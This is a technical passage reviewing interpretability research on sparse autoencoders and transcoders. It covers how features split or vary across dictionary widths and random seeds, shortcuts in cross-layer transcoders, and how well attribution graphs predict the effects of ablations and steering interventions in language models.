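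Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. To test completeness, they developed stitching, which moves features from a large SAE into a smaller one and measures whether the reconstruction improves.

Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for the residual stream in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. For each feature in a larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, adding the feature to the smaller SAE usually lowered the squared error, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. They call these novel features. If the similarity was higher, adding the feature usually raised the error, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice. They call these reconstruction features and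 swapped them in for their counterparts instead of adding them.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. Adding these 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smallest SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the second-smallest.

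Novel features are direct evidence that part of the reconstruction error comes from absent features. In a graph built with the smaller dictionary, any contribution from "make sure" would have to pass through an error node or through features with the wrong label.

The threshold of 0.7 is a rule of thumb that worked for these SAEs. For two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000 features, the researchers had to lower it to 0.4 to separate features that helped from features that didn't.

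### Features of large dictionaries decompose

Swapping in the reconstruction features lowered the average number of active features. Some of the reconstruction features were narrower versions of a feature in the smaller SAE, but others resembled several of its features at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe every coloured shape, using two features at a time. A dictionary with nine can have a separate feature for each combination, such as "blue square". It is sparser because it needs only one feature at a time, but it has no feature for "blue".

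To look for such combinations in practice, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first, treating each direction as an activation. The meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 features to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 SAE. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

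GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of the parts. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the original feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled features from an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. When the researchers replaced the parts with those features and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions got only slightly worse.

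The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. The multiple-choice test was fairly easy because the wrong answers were random features, few of which relate to German science.

Overlapping directions don't show that the model assembles "Einstein" from parts. A model could recognise Einstein in one step and place his direction near "scientist" so that later layers treat him as one. In that case, "Einstein" would be the right node for studying how the model recognises the name, and "scientist" would be the right node for studying what a later layer does with it. The study does rule out, at least for the two models tested, that a wide enough SAE would find features that can't be divided further.

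### What this does to a circuit

Suppose a circuit keeps every node with an average effect above 0.1, and a feature in a small dictionary has an average effect of 0.12. In a larger dictionary, three features replace it, each with an average effect of 0.04. All three fall below the threshold, so the concept the original feature represented disappears from the circuit, although the model hasn't changed.

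An average of 0.04 can arise in two ways. Features for letters and digits in base64 text may each contribute 0.12 on a different third of the inputs and nothing on the rest. A graph for a single prompt would then still contain one of them, and only the averaged circuit would lose the concept. But features can also divide the effect on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on the word "Digital" in one prompt, each for a different range of cases and contexts. If each contributed 0.04, the concept would be missing from single-prompt graphs too.

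Ameisen and colleagues also looked for cases where different features play the same role on different prompts. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and searched the model's cross-layer transcoder for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the transcoder got larger.

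Each of these narrow features may represent something real, such as a particular kind of context in which "during" is the next word. But a researcher can't tell by comparing node lists whether the model uses one mechanism across all twelve prompts. Splitting could also partly explain why Li and Subramani found that the features in their circuits mostly didn't recur from one example of a task to the next. A smaller dictionary would give more general features but leave more of the computation in the error nodes.

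### Training again from another seed

Changing only the seed is a harsher test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order. Features have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to pair them one-to-one across the two SAEs and maximize total similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

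The SAEs trained on an MLP output in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Those trained on an MLP in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the overlap only slowly. With nine seeds on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

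Many of the unshared features would pass an ordinary interpretability check. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something unrelated. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a good description does not guarantee that a second run would find the same node.

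The overlap shrank as the SAEs got wider, so making the dictionary larger may not solve the problem of missing features. The overlap also shrank when more features were active per token, but it increased with longer training.

### Unstable features in shared subspaces

A feature can be missing from a second dictionary because that dictionary lacks the information, or because it represents the information with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's direction.

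About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about three quarters of the other runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing randomly chosen stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, while stable features more often responded to whole phrases and grammatical roles.

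This is encouraging for circuits, which consist of features with large effects. But the experiment measured the effects of random groups of features on ordinary text. An unstable feature can still matter a lot on a particular prompt, especially in a task about spelling or formatting.

Although the unstable features themselves didn't reappear, the subspaces they occupied did. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of another SAE almost as well as for its own. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three directions in one dictionary are

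$$(1,0,0), \quad (0,1,0), \quad (0,0,1),$$

and in a second dictionary they are

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1), \quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2), \quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the same three dimensions. But the highest similarity between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is $2/3 \approx 0.67$, so the dictionaries share no features at a threshold of 0.7.

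The two dictionaries also give different circuits. For the activation $(1, 1, 0)$, the metric $x_1 + x_2$ equals 2. The first dictionary has two nodes that contribute 1 each. The second has one node that contributes 1.78 and two that contribute 0.11 each. With a threshold of 0.5, the first graph has two nodes and the second has one, although the total effect through the subspace is the same.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowded subspaces can produce unstable features, though the researchers say it doesn't prove that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

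The real subspaces are also much larger than a plane. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupied 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the unstable features' share would be roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. The "same subspace" finding is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a subspace that large leaves a lot of room for different features.

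### Why the studies disagree

Leask and colleagues had found much more agreement than either of these studies. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features had a close counterpart. The results are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Model | Type of SAE | Directions compared | Average share of features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | ReLU | Decoder | 94% |
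| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 features | Decoder | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, about 33,000 features | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | TopK, about 131,000 features | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

The type of SAE explains a good part of the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several types on the same layer with the same number of features:

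| Type of SAE | L0 | FVU | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.167 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.124 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features, which fits the high agreement that Leask and colleagues found. But its FVU was about 1.5 times that of the TopK SAE, so a researcher who switched to ReLU to get more reproducible nodes would also get larger error nodes.

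Requiring each feature to have its own partner in the matching, instead of letting several share one, made almost no difference in either of the studies that checked. Raising the similarity threshold, however, lowers the share of stable features for every type of SAE but doesn't change how the types rank. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, which may have lowered their figures further. This requirement makes sense for circuits because a feature's incoming edges depend on its encoder.

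Training length also accounts for some of the instability, but probably not all of it. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* studied SAEs on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when their feature directions agreed across seeds no better than random directions would. Agreement then kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, until the average similarity between a feature and its closest counterpart levelled off at 0.73. Stopping training when the loss flattens may therefore produce features that depend heavily on the seed.

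Liu reports the same pattern for Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Given enough training, SAEs of very different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the similarity expected from random directions. This can be consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider SAEs agree less, because Liu reports similarity as a multiple of chance, while they report the share of features that match. In the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410M, the best match for a random direction among several thousand others has a similarity of about 0.11. Four and a half times that is only about 0.5, so many of the features would fail a threshold of 0.7.

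When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. More training therefore helps, but neither study found that it makes TopK dictionaries fully reproducible.

### Supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping related features by hand into "supernodes". In the graph for the acronym "DAG", the three features on "Digital" become one node because all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with D. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They want the members of a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

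Grouping restores the lost effect in the earlier example, since three features at 0.04 add up to 0.12. But it works only on features that are still in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues prune before grouping, so if a concept has split into enough small features, pruning could remove them all before they are grouped.

They acknowledge that grouping takes a lot of work and is partly subjective. They tried to automate it by clustering decoder directions or edges, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. They also included some features with mixed meanings, such as one in the Michael Jordan group that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Because different features may be active on different prompts, it is hard to tell whether a supernode in one graph is the same as a supernode in another.

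Arora and colleagues also had to sort neurons into groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin" before their state-capitals circuit made sense. Later researchers can check the same 23 neurons, but the features in a supernode exist only in the dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained.

### Training dictionaries differently

A Matryoshka SAE is meant to keep general and specific features in one dictionary. It trains several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest set of features has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and so does each larger set, which includes the smaller ones. If "starts with S" is in the smallest set and "short" is not, the general feature has to be active on "short", because no other feature in the set can supply that information. This removes much of the incentive for absorption. Ameisen and colleagues mention Matryoshka SAEs as a possible remedy for features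 at the wrong level of generality, but didn't use them.

The HierarchicalTopK SAE in the table above uses a related idea, training one dictionary to reconstruct activations with several different numbers of active features. It had far fewer unstable features than ordinary TopK, but its FVU was higher, at 0.124 compared with 0.108. The ReLU SAE's loss in reconstruction was much larger. The experiment didn't measure absorption.

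In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead blame the encoder. They replace its single step with an optimisation that searches for the best feature activations for each input separately. Compared with the average of six types of SAE, this made the feature directions 17.6% more consistent across seeds and the activations 35.9% more consistent. However, the features no longer have fixed encoder vectors, which the transcoder edge formula needs for circuits.

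*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter goal. It calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data are certain to give approximately the same directions and activations, apart from their order and sign. Classical dictionary learning often meets this standard, but the paper argues that several properties of SAEs hinder identifiability.

Another approach keeps the usual training and selects the features that recur across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But some features became less stable during this training, which suggests that the less repeatable directions help with reconstruction. The method also requires several full training runs,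 which would take a lot of compute for a cross-layer transcoder with millions of features.

### Choosing a width or a subspace

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary width that suits the task instead of looking for one correct dictionary. A general rule for choosing the width is unlikely, because its effect varied in their own tests. On eight classification datasets, the accuracy of the best single feature sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the SAE got wider. On a benchmark for removing one concept without disturbing others, wider SAEs generally did worse, though not with every increase in width.

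This advice is practical, but it gives researchers a lot of freedom. If they try five widths and publish the graph that is easiest to explain, its tidiness is weak evidence about the model. The result would be much more convincing if they chose the width using separate prompts or showed the same behaviour at two widths.

The work on subspaces suggests that when two dictionaries divide the same subspace differently, the subspace itself could be the node. This might work well for small, orderly subspaces. In GPT-2, for example, a cluster of SAE features for the days of the week forms a circle. A single node for all seven days would keep the same total effect however a dictionary divided the circle. But a node for a subspace of several hundred dimensions would be no easier to interpret than an error node.

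### Arbitrary nodes or different resolutions

Changing the dictionary's width mostly seems to change the resolution of the node set. Separate features for uppercase and lowercase L are as legitimate as one feature for both. The test is whether the two descriptions agree where they overlap, as they do when a broad feature contributes 0.12 and the narrower features that replace it contribute 0.12 in total. Absorption fails this test, because a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on "short" is mislabelled at any resolution.

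Changes caused by the seed are harder to defend in this way, because nobody chooses a seed to see more detail. Still, they are far from making every node arbitrary. About half of the features in the GPT-2 study came back in nearly every run, and these mattered most to the model's predictions. Features were less stable in wide TopK dictionaries on larger models, where most had no match, and those dictionaries are closer to the ones researchers use for circuits. Overlap between dictionaries doesn't show how well whole graphs carry over from one seed to another, which requires a separate test.

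Neurons avoid the problem because the model determines them, not the dictionary. Some of the repeatable features in transcoders turn out to be copies of neurons. But a fixed unit isn't necessarily meaningful, and a polysemantic neuron is just as hard to label each time it is examined.

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, yet its neurons are as fixed as those of a trained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed. Comparing seeds can therefore expose the kind of meaningless dictionary that Heap and colleagues found can pass automated ratings. Comparing neurons across studies offers no such check, because a model's neurons are the same in every study whether or not they mean anything.

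## Whether the graphs predict interventions

An attribution graph predicts what will happen when someone changes the model's internal state. If a feature for Texas contributes to the answer "Austin", suppressing it should make "Austin" less likely. In the Dallas example, researchers suppressed the Texas feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses this case to argue that a graph is only a hypothesis until an intervention tests it. Reproducing the model's output doesn't test the graph, because the local replacement model matches that output however bad its transcoders are.

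Some of a graph's predictions about interventions can hardly fail either. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed when they intervene, so the direct effect of one feature on a later one is close to arithmetic. In the earlier toy example, removing one unit of B lowers the later feature's preactivation by about 2.2 in the original model too. If a graph contains the path A → B → C → output, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically. The intervention is informative because it tests whether the original MLPs respond to that change as the transcoder would, so that C and the output fall as well.

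### Ranking the effects of features

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. They applied each ablation over three layers, starting with the feature's own. The graphs' influence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features identically. In the three examples they plot, few pairs had a high influence score but no effect, or the reverse.

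Researchers can therefore use influence scores to choose which connections to examine first. But the correlation is a lenient test of mechanism because it compares only the ranks of absolute effects. A graph whose effects were all ten times too large, or had the wrong sign, would score just as well. The correlation also includes directly connected pairs, for which agreement is nearly guaranteed. A score for indirectly connected pairs alone would be a more informative test.

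The same experiment gives some evidence that the indirect paths carry information. Influence summed over all paths was a better predictor of how much ablating a feature would change the next-token probabilities than the feature's direct edge to the output. The direct edge was in turn a better predictor than the feature's activation.

*DifFRACT* runs a similar pairwise test with per-layer transcoders on the image generator FLUX.1. It ablates the 30 most influential features in each graph one at a time in the original generator, and reports agreement comparable to that of Ameisen and colleagues.

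### The response of the whole model

A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare the full vectors of resulting changes at each later layer. Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the change, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

These two numbers fit together. If the predicted change is $r$ times as long as the true one and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the normalized squared error is

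$$1 + r^2 - 1.6r.$$

This equals 0.4 when $r$ is 0.6 or 1, and no value of $r$ brings it below 0.36. So one layer later, most of the error comes from the direction of the predicted change, which is off by about 37 degrees, not its length.

The discrepancies then compound over later layers. The direction gets gradually worse, and the length can become very inaccurate. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on length. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and an intervention adds a perpendicular vector of length 10. The total length becomes about 14, so the original model's denominator grows by a factor of 1.4, while the replacement model's stays the same. The added vector then reaches the next MLP 1.4 times too strong, and this can recur at every layer. But smaller dictionaries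 have the same frozen denominators, so freezing alone doesn't explain why larger dictionaries do worse.

Larger dictionaries also have lower reconstruction error and higher replacement scores, so neither measure can replace a test with interventions. Switching to per-layer transcoders didn't solve the problem. They matched the direction of the original model's response about as well as cross-layer transcoders did. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change but grew slightly faster after that.

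### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

The Copenhagen example shows a further problem with cross-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph contains a loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features. The cross-layer graph replaces this loop with Copenhagen features in layer 1.

The two graphs imply different results for removing the Denmark direction halfway through the model. The later Copenhagen signal would weaken according to the per-layer graph, but stay the same according to the cross-layer graph, where the layer 1 features have already determined it. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the original model contains the loop.

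*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies this kind of divergence in a toy model whose mechanism the researchers set by hand. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or $-1$ and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

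$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, $e$ and $g$ are 1 and $f$ and $h$ are 0, so $i = 1$. If only one XOR is true, the sum in the last line and $i$ are both 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. Given enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only first-layer features, which wrote the second layer's output directly. Of the eight features in use, four each detected a different one of the four inputs that make the expression true. One such feature could be $\text{JumpReLU}(a-b+c-d)$ with a threshold of 3, which is 4 on the input above and 0 on the other fifteen. With decoder weights of $\tfrac14$, it produces $e = g = 1$ in the first layer and $i = 1$ in the second.

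Setting $e$ to 0 after the first layer exposes the shortcut. The original model then computes $i = \text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$, but the cross-layer graph predicts that $i$ stays at 1, because the feature's contribution to $i$ doesn't pass through $e$. The per-layer transcoder that the researchers trained for comparison did compute $i$ from the intermediate values, as the original model does.

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues charge each feature

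$$\tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec}}\|\,a\big),$$

where $a$ is its activation, $c$ is a constant and $\|W_{\text{dec}}\|$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Let $ca = 1$ and let each decoder vector have length 1. A feature that writes to one layer costs $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. Writing to a second layer raises the joint length to $\sqrt2$ and the cost to 0.89. A separate feature for the second layer would add another 0.76. The extra decoder vector is therefore about six times cheaper than the extra feature, even when the extra feature is the one that matches the model.

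The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive contribution to the top token came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whereas the contribution built up evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders. Both patterns would also appear if the cross-layer features only worked as intended, representing a persistent concept once, at the layer where it first appears.

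*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a different pattern in a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B that selects the $k$ strongest features across all layers together. The transcoder learned to concentrate its features in the intermediate layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. A TopK rule doesn't penalize decoder vectors, so if lightly penalized decoders always pushed features into the first layers, the effect should have been strongest here. Crowding in the early layers therefore isn't inevitable, though the result doesn't rule out skipped steps.

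In the most concrete case, the two kinds of transcoder give different accounts of memorization. Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software license's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Negative steering on these features changes the prediction to "selling", and it has a similar effect on an invented license that the model can't have memorized. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which resembles a lookup from the license's tokens to the answer. The steering result favours the per-layer account, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be right.

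In online discussion of the work, one reader asked why the skipped step matters, since a single-layer network could compute the same function. The researchers answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and the original model used two steps. The reader also thought the license case showed only that one dictionary had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the training loss makes such misses systematic.

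Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than 1 and $-1$. The feature constructed above would fail that test. For $(0.8, -0.8, 0.8, -0.8)$, the original model gives $e = g = 0.6$ and $i = 0.2$, while the feature equals 3.2 and writes $i = 0.8$. The researchers agreed that such tests are useful but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, two models could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, so their outputs would match on every input.

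The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, so that two vectors incur twice the penalty of one. A commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

### Features that enter and leave the selection

A graph can also mispredict an intervention because it contains only the features that were active beforehand. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this matters for TopK SAEs on the residual streams of adjacent layers in small Pythia models. The encoder gives every feature a score, and the SAE keeps the $k$ highest. If an intervention pushes a feature's score across the cutoff, that feature's coefficient jumps.

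Suppose an SAE has $k = 2$ and three features whose directions are the coordinate axes, and the activation is $(5, 3, 2.9)$. The feature scores are also 5, 3 and 2.9, so the SAE keeps the first two features. Its reconstruction is $(5, 3, 0)$ and the error is $(0, 0, 2.9)$. An intervention in the previous layer then changes the activation to $(5, 2.8, 2.9)$. The third feature now outranks the second, so the coefficients change from $(5, 3, 0)$ to $(5, 0, 2.9)$. An ordinary attribution graph predicts $(5, 2.8, 0)$ because it keeps the original selection of features.

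Such swaps are common. Across five public pairs of SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89% of cases. Where the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in coefficients. Lowering a feature by 10% changed the selection in only 19 to 25% of cases.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including the scores of unselected features, and then selects the top $k$ again. In the example, it gives exactly $(5, 0, 2.9)$. On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, the margin graph reduced the median error in the predicted coefficient change from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. The method is exact if the layer between the SAEs responds linearly to the intervention.

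Li found much less of a problem with ReLU SAEs. A ReLU feature fades to zero instead of dropping out suddenly, and the ordinary graph's median error was 0.075. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which Li defines a margin for but didn't test. JumpReLU features also switch on and off abruptly, but each has its own threshold, so turning one feature off doesn't automatically turn another on.

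### Why better coefficients predicted the output less well

Li then inserted each graph's predicted coefficients into Pythia-70M, kept the old reconstruction error and ran the rest of the model. On a subject-verb agreement task, Li measured how closely this reproduced the intervention's true effect on the model's preference for the correct verb. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary one. Predicting no effect would have given an error of 0.237, so the margin graph did worse on the output than predicting no effect, even though it was far better than the ordinary graph at predicting coefficients.

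The reconstruction error explains the reversal. In the example, the intervention moves the error from $(0, 0, 2.9)$ to $(0, 2.8, 0)$, because the third feature's content is now in the reconstruction and the second feature's isn't. Anyone who keeps the old error gets:

| | Predicted coefficients | Resulting activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph | (5, 2.8, 0) | (5, 2.8, 2.9) |
| Margin graph | (5, 0, 2.9) | (5, 0, 5.8) |
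| True values | (5, 0, 2.9) | (5, 2.8, 2.9) |

The margin graph has the right coefficients, but it counts the third feature's content twice and omits the second feature's. The ordinary graph gets the activation right despite having the wrong coefficients. The activation's actual change is 0.2. The decoded change in coefficients has length 4.2, but a nearly opposite change in the error cancels almost all of it. In the public TopK SAEs, the decoded change from features entering and leaving was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total change in the activation.

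One set of active features can therefore replace another in the dictionary with almost no corresponding change in the model. This also makes it risky to follow a path through several SAEs by decoding the predicted coefficients at each one. When Li did this across two layers, the error was 0.884 for the ordinary graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Passing the change through both layers in the residual stream, without decoding it in between, gave an error of 0.053.

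For a small number of interventions, rerunning the layer gives the new coefficients without either graph. On an Nvidia A100, this took 2.9 milliseconds for all 48 interventions at one token position, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

### Transferring a graph between seeds

The cutoff also affects whether two training runs give the same graph. Li trained SAEs on the same two layers from six random seeds and tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's. Matching features one to one recovered only 22% of the graph's squared weights, while writing each feature as a sparse combination of the other seed's features recovered 57%. Only a fifth of the decoder directions needed just one feature from the other seed, which fits the earlier finding that different seeds divide shared subspaces differently.

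A graph for a real input covers only the features active on it. For the edges between one seed's active features, the combinations recovered 85% when they could include any of the other seed's features, but only 47% when limited to the features selected for that other seed. Most of the loss came from excluding features just below the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the difference, while adding back a random tenth made up 11%.

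The graphs from the two seeds thus capture much of the same underlying computation, more than the low overlap between individual features suggests, but they show different parts of it. Researchers reading a printed graph look only at the active nodes, and that version of the graph transfers badly.

### Removing one feature at a time

Even if the graph is uncertain, ablating a feature in the original model at least measures what that feature contributes. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for features that respond to a single token, where the expected effect is clear because removing a feature for "cat" should lower the logit of "cat". They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream and compared the fall in the logit with the effect of removing other features of similar strength. The single-token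 features had a significantly larger effect in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across five models.

Part of this effect could be geometric. Cho and colleagues chose features whose decoder directions lie close to a token's embedding, and subtracting such a direction might lower the token's logit regardless of what the feature does in the model. They therefore repeated the test against control features whose decoder directions are equally close to an embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

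Calling most of these features "necessary" still overstates their effect. Removing a feature for a content noun lowered the noun's logit by an average of 0.063, which reduces its odds by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.52.

The effect of removing a feature also depended on its layer. Late-layer features changed the output directly, and on Gemma 2 2B removing one damaged the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing an early-layer feature. Removing an early feature mainly disrupted the layers after it, so its effect on the output ran through long indirect paths, where the replacement model's predictions are least accurate.

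Cho and colleagues also checked, at the layer of the ablation, whether the residual stream still pointed to the token after the feature was removed. With Llama Scope SAEs, the token kept a similar rank 96 to 98% of the time, so something else in the residual stream carried the same information. With Gemma Scope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models, it did so 62 to 71% of the time. Cho and colleagues attribute such differences to how each family of SAEs was trained. But the Llama Scope results come from Llama-based models and the Gemma Scope results from Gemma models, so differences between the models may also contribute. Two comparisons within Gemma models gave effects in opposite directions. A researcher who changes dictionaries should therefore repeat the ablations.

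### Moving several features at once

When several features carry the same information, removing one may do little, so researchers often change a whole group. Ameisen and colleagues usually intervene on groups they call supernodes, and typically set every feature in the group to the negative of its original value. In the graph for "36+59=", one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Negating the features for the 6 in 36 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, and negating those for the 9 in 59 changed it to 91. Only the last digit changed in each case, as the graph predicts.

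The graph doesn't predict which digit will replace the 5. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself, since $9 + 9$ ends in 8. By the same logic, reversing the 9 should have given 92, since $6 + 6$ ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The intervention confirms that two separate paths exist but doesn't establish their details.

A successful group intervention shows that the combined change affects the output, but not that every member contributes. Suppose three features contribute 2, 0.1 and $-0.3$ to a logit. Reversing all three lowers the logit by 3.6, so the test succeeds even though the second feature has almost no effect and the third has the opposite effect. Testing every combination would show whether each feature contributes, but a supernode of six features has 63 combinations. The same limit applies to the groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues scaled up and down.

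Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers for their interventions and used the one with the largest effect. Some groups of features needed stronger steering than others. For example, the supernode for "say _A", which contains a single feature, had little effect on the acronym at a factor of $-1$ but a visible one at $-5$. Choosing layers and strengths this way makes a positive result easier to get. A fair control would apply the same search to random groups of features.

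Larger interventions also take the model further from the state in which the graph was computed. On Li's own SAEs, the margin graph's error rose from 0.287 when he removed two features together to 0.458 when he removed sixteen. On the public Pythia-70M pair, where removing sixteen features removes everything the SAE selects at a position, the margin graph did slightly worse than the ordinary graph, with an error of 0.670 against 0.631.

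Group interventions provide the least evidence about the choice of nodes. If two dictionaries divide the same subspace into different features, changing the whole group of features in either dictionary can add nearly the same vector to the residual stream. The model's response would then support both graphs equally, even if they share no features.
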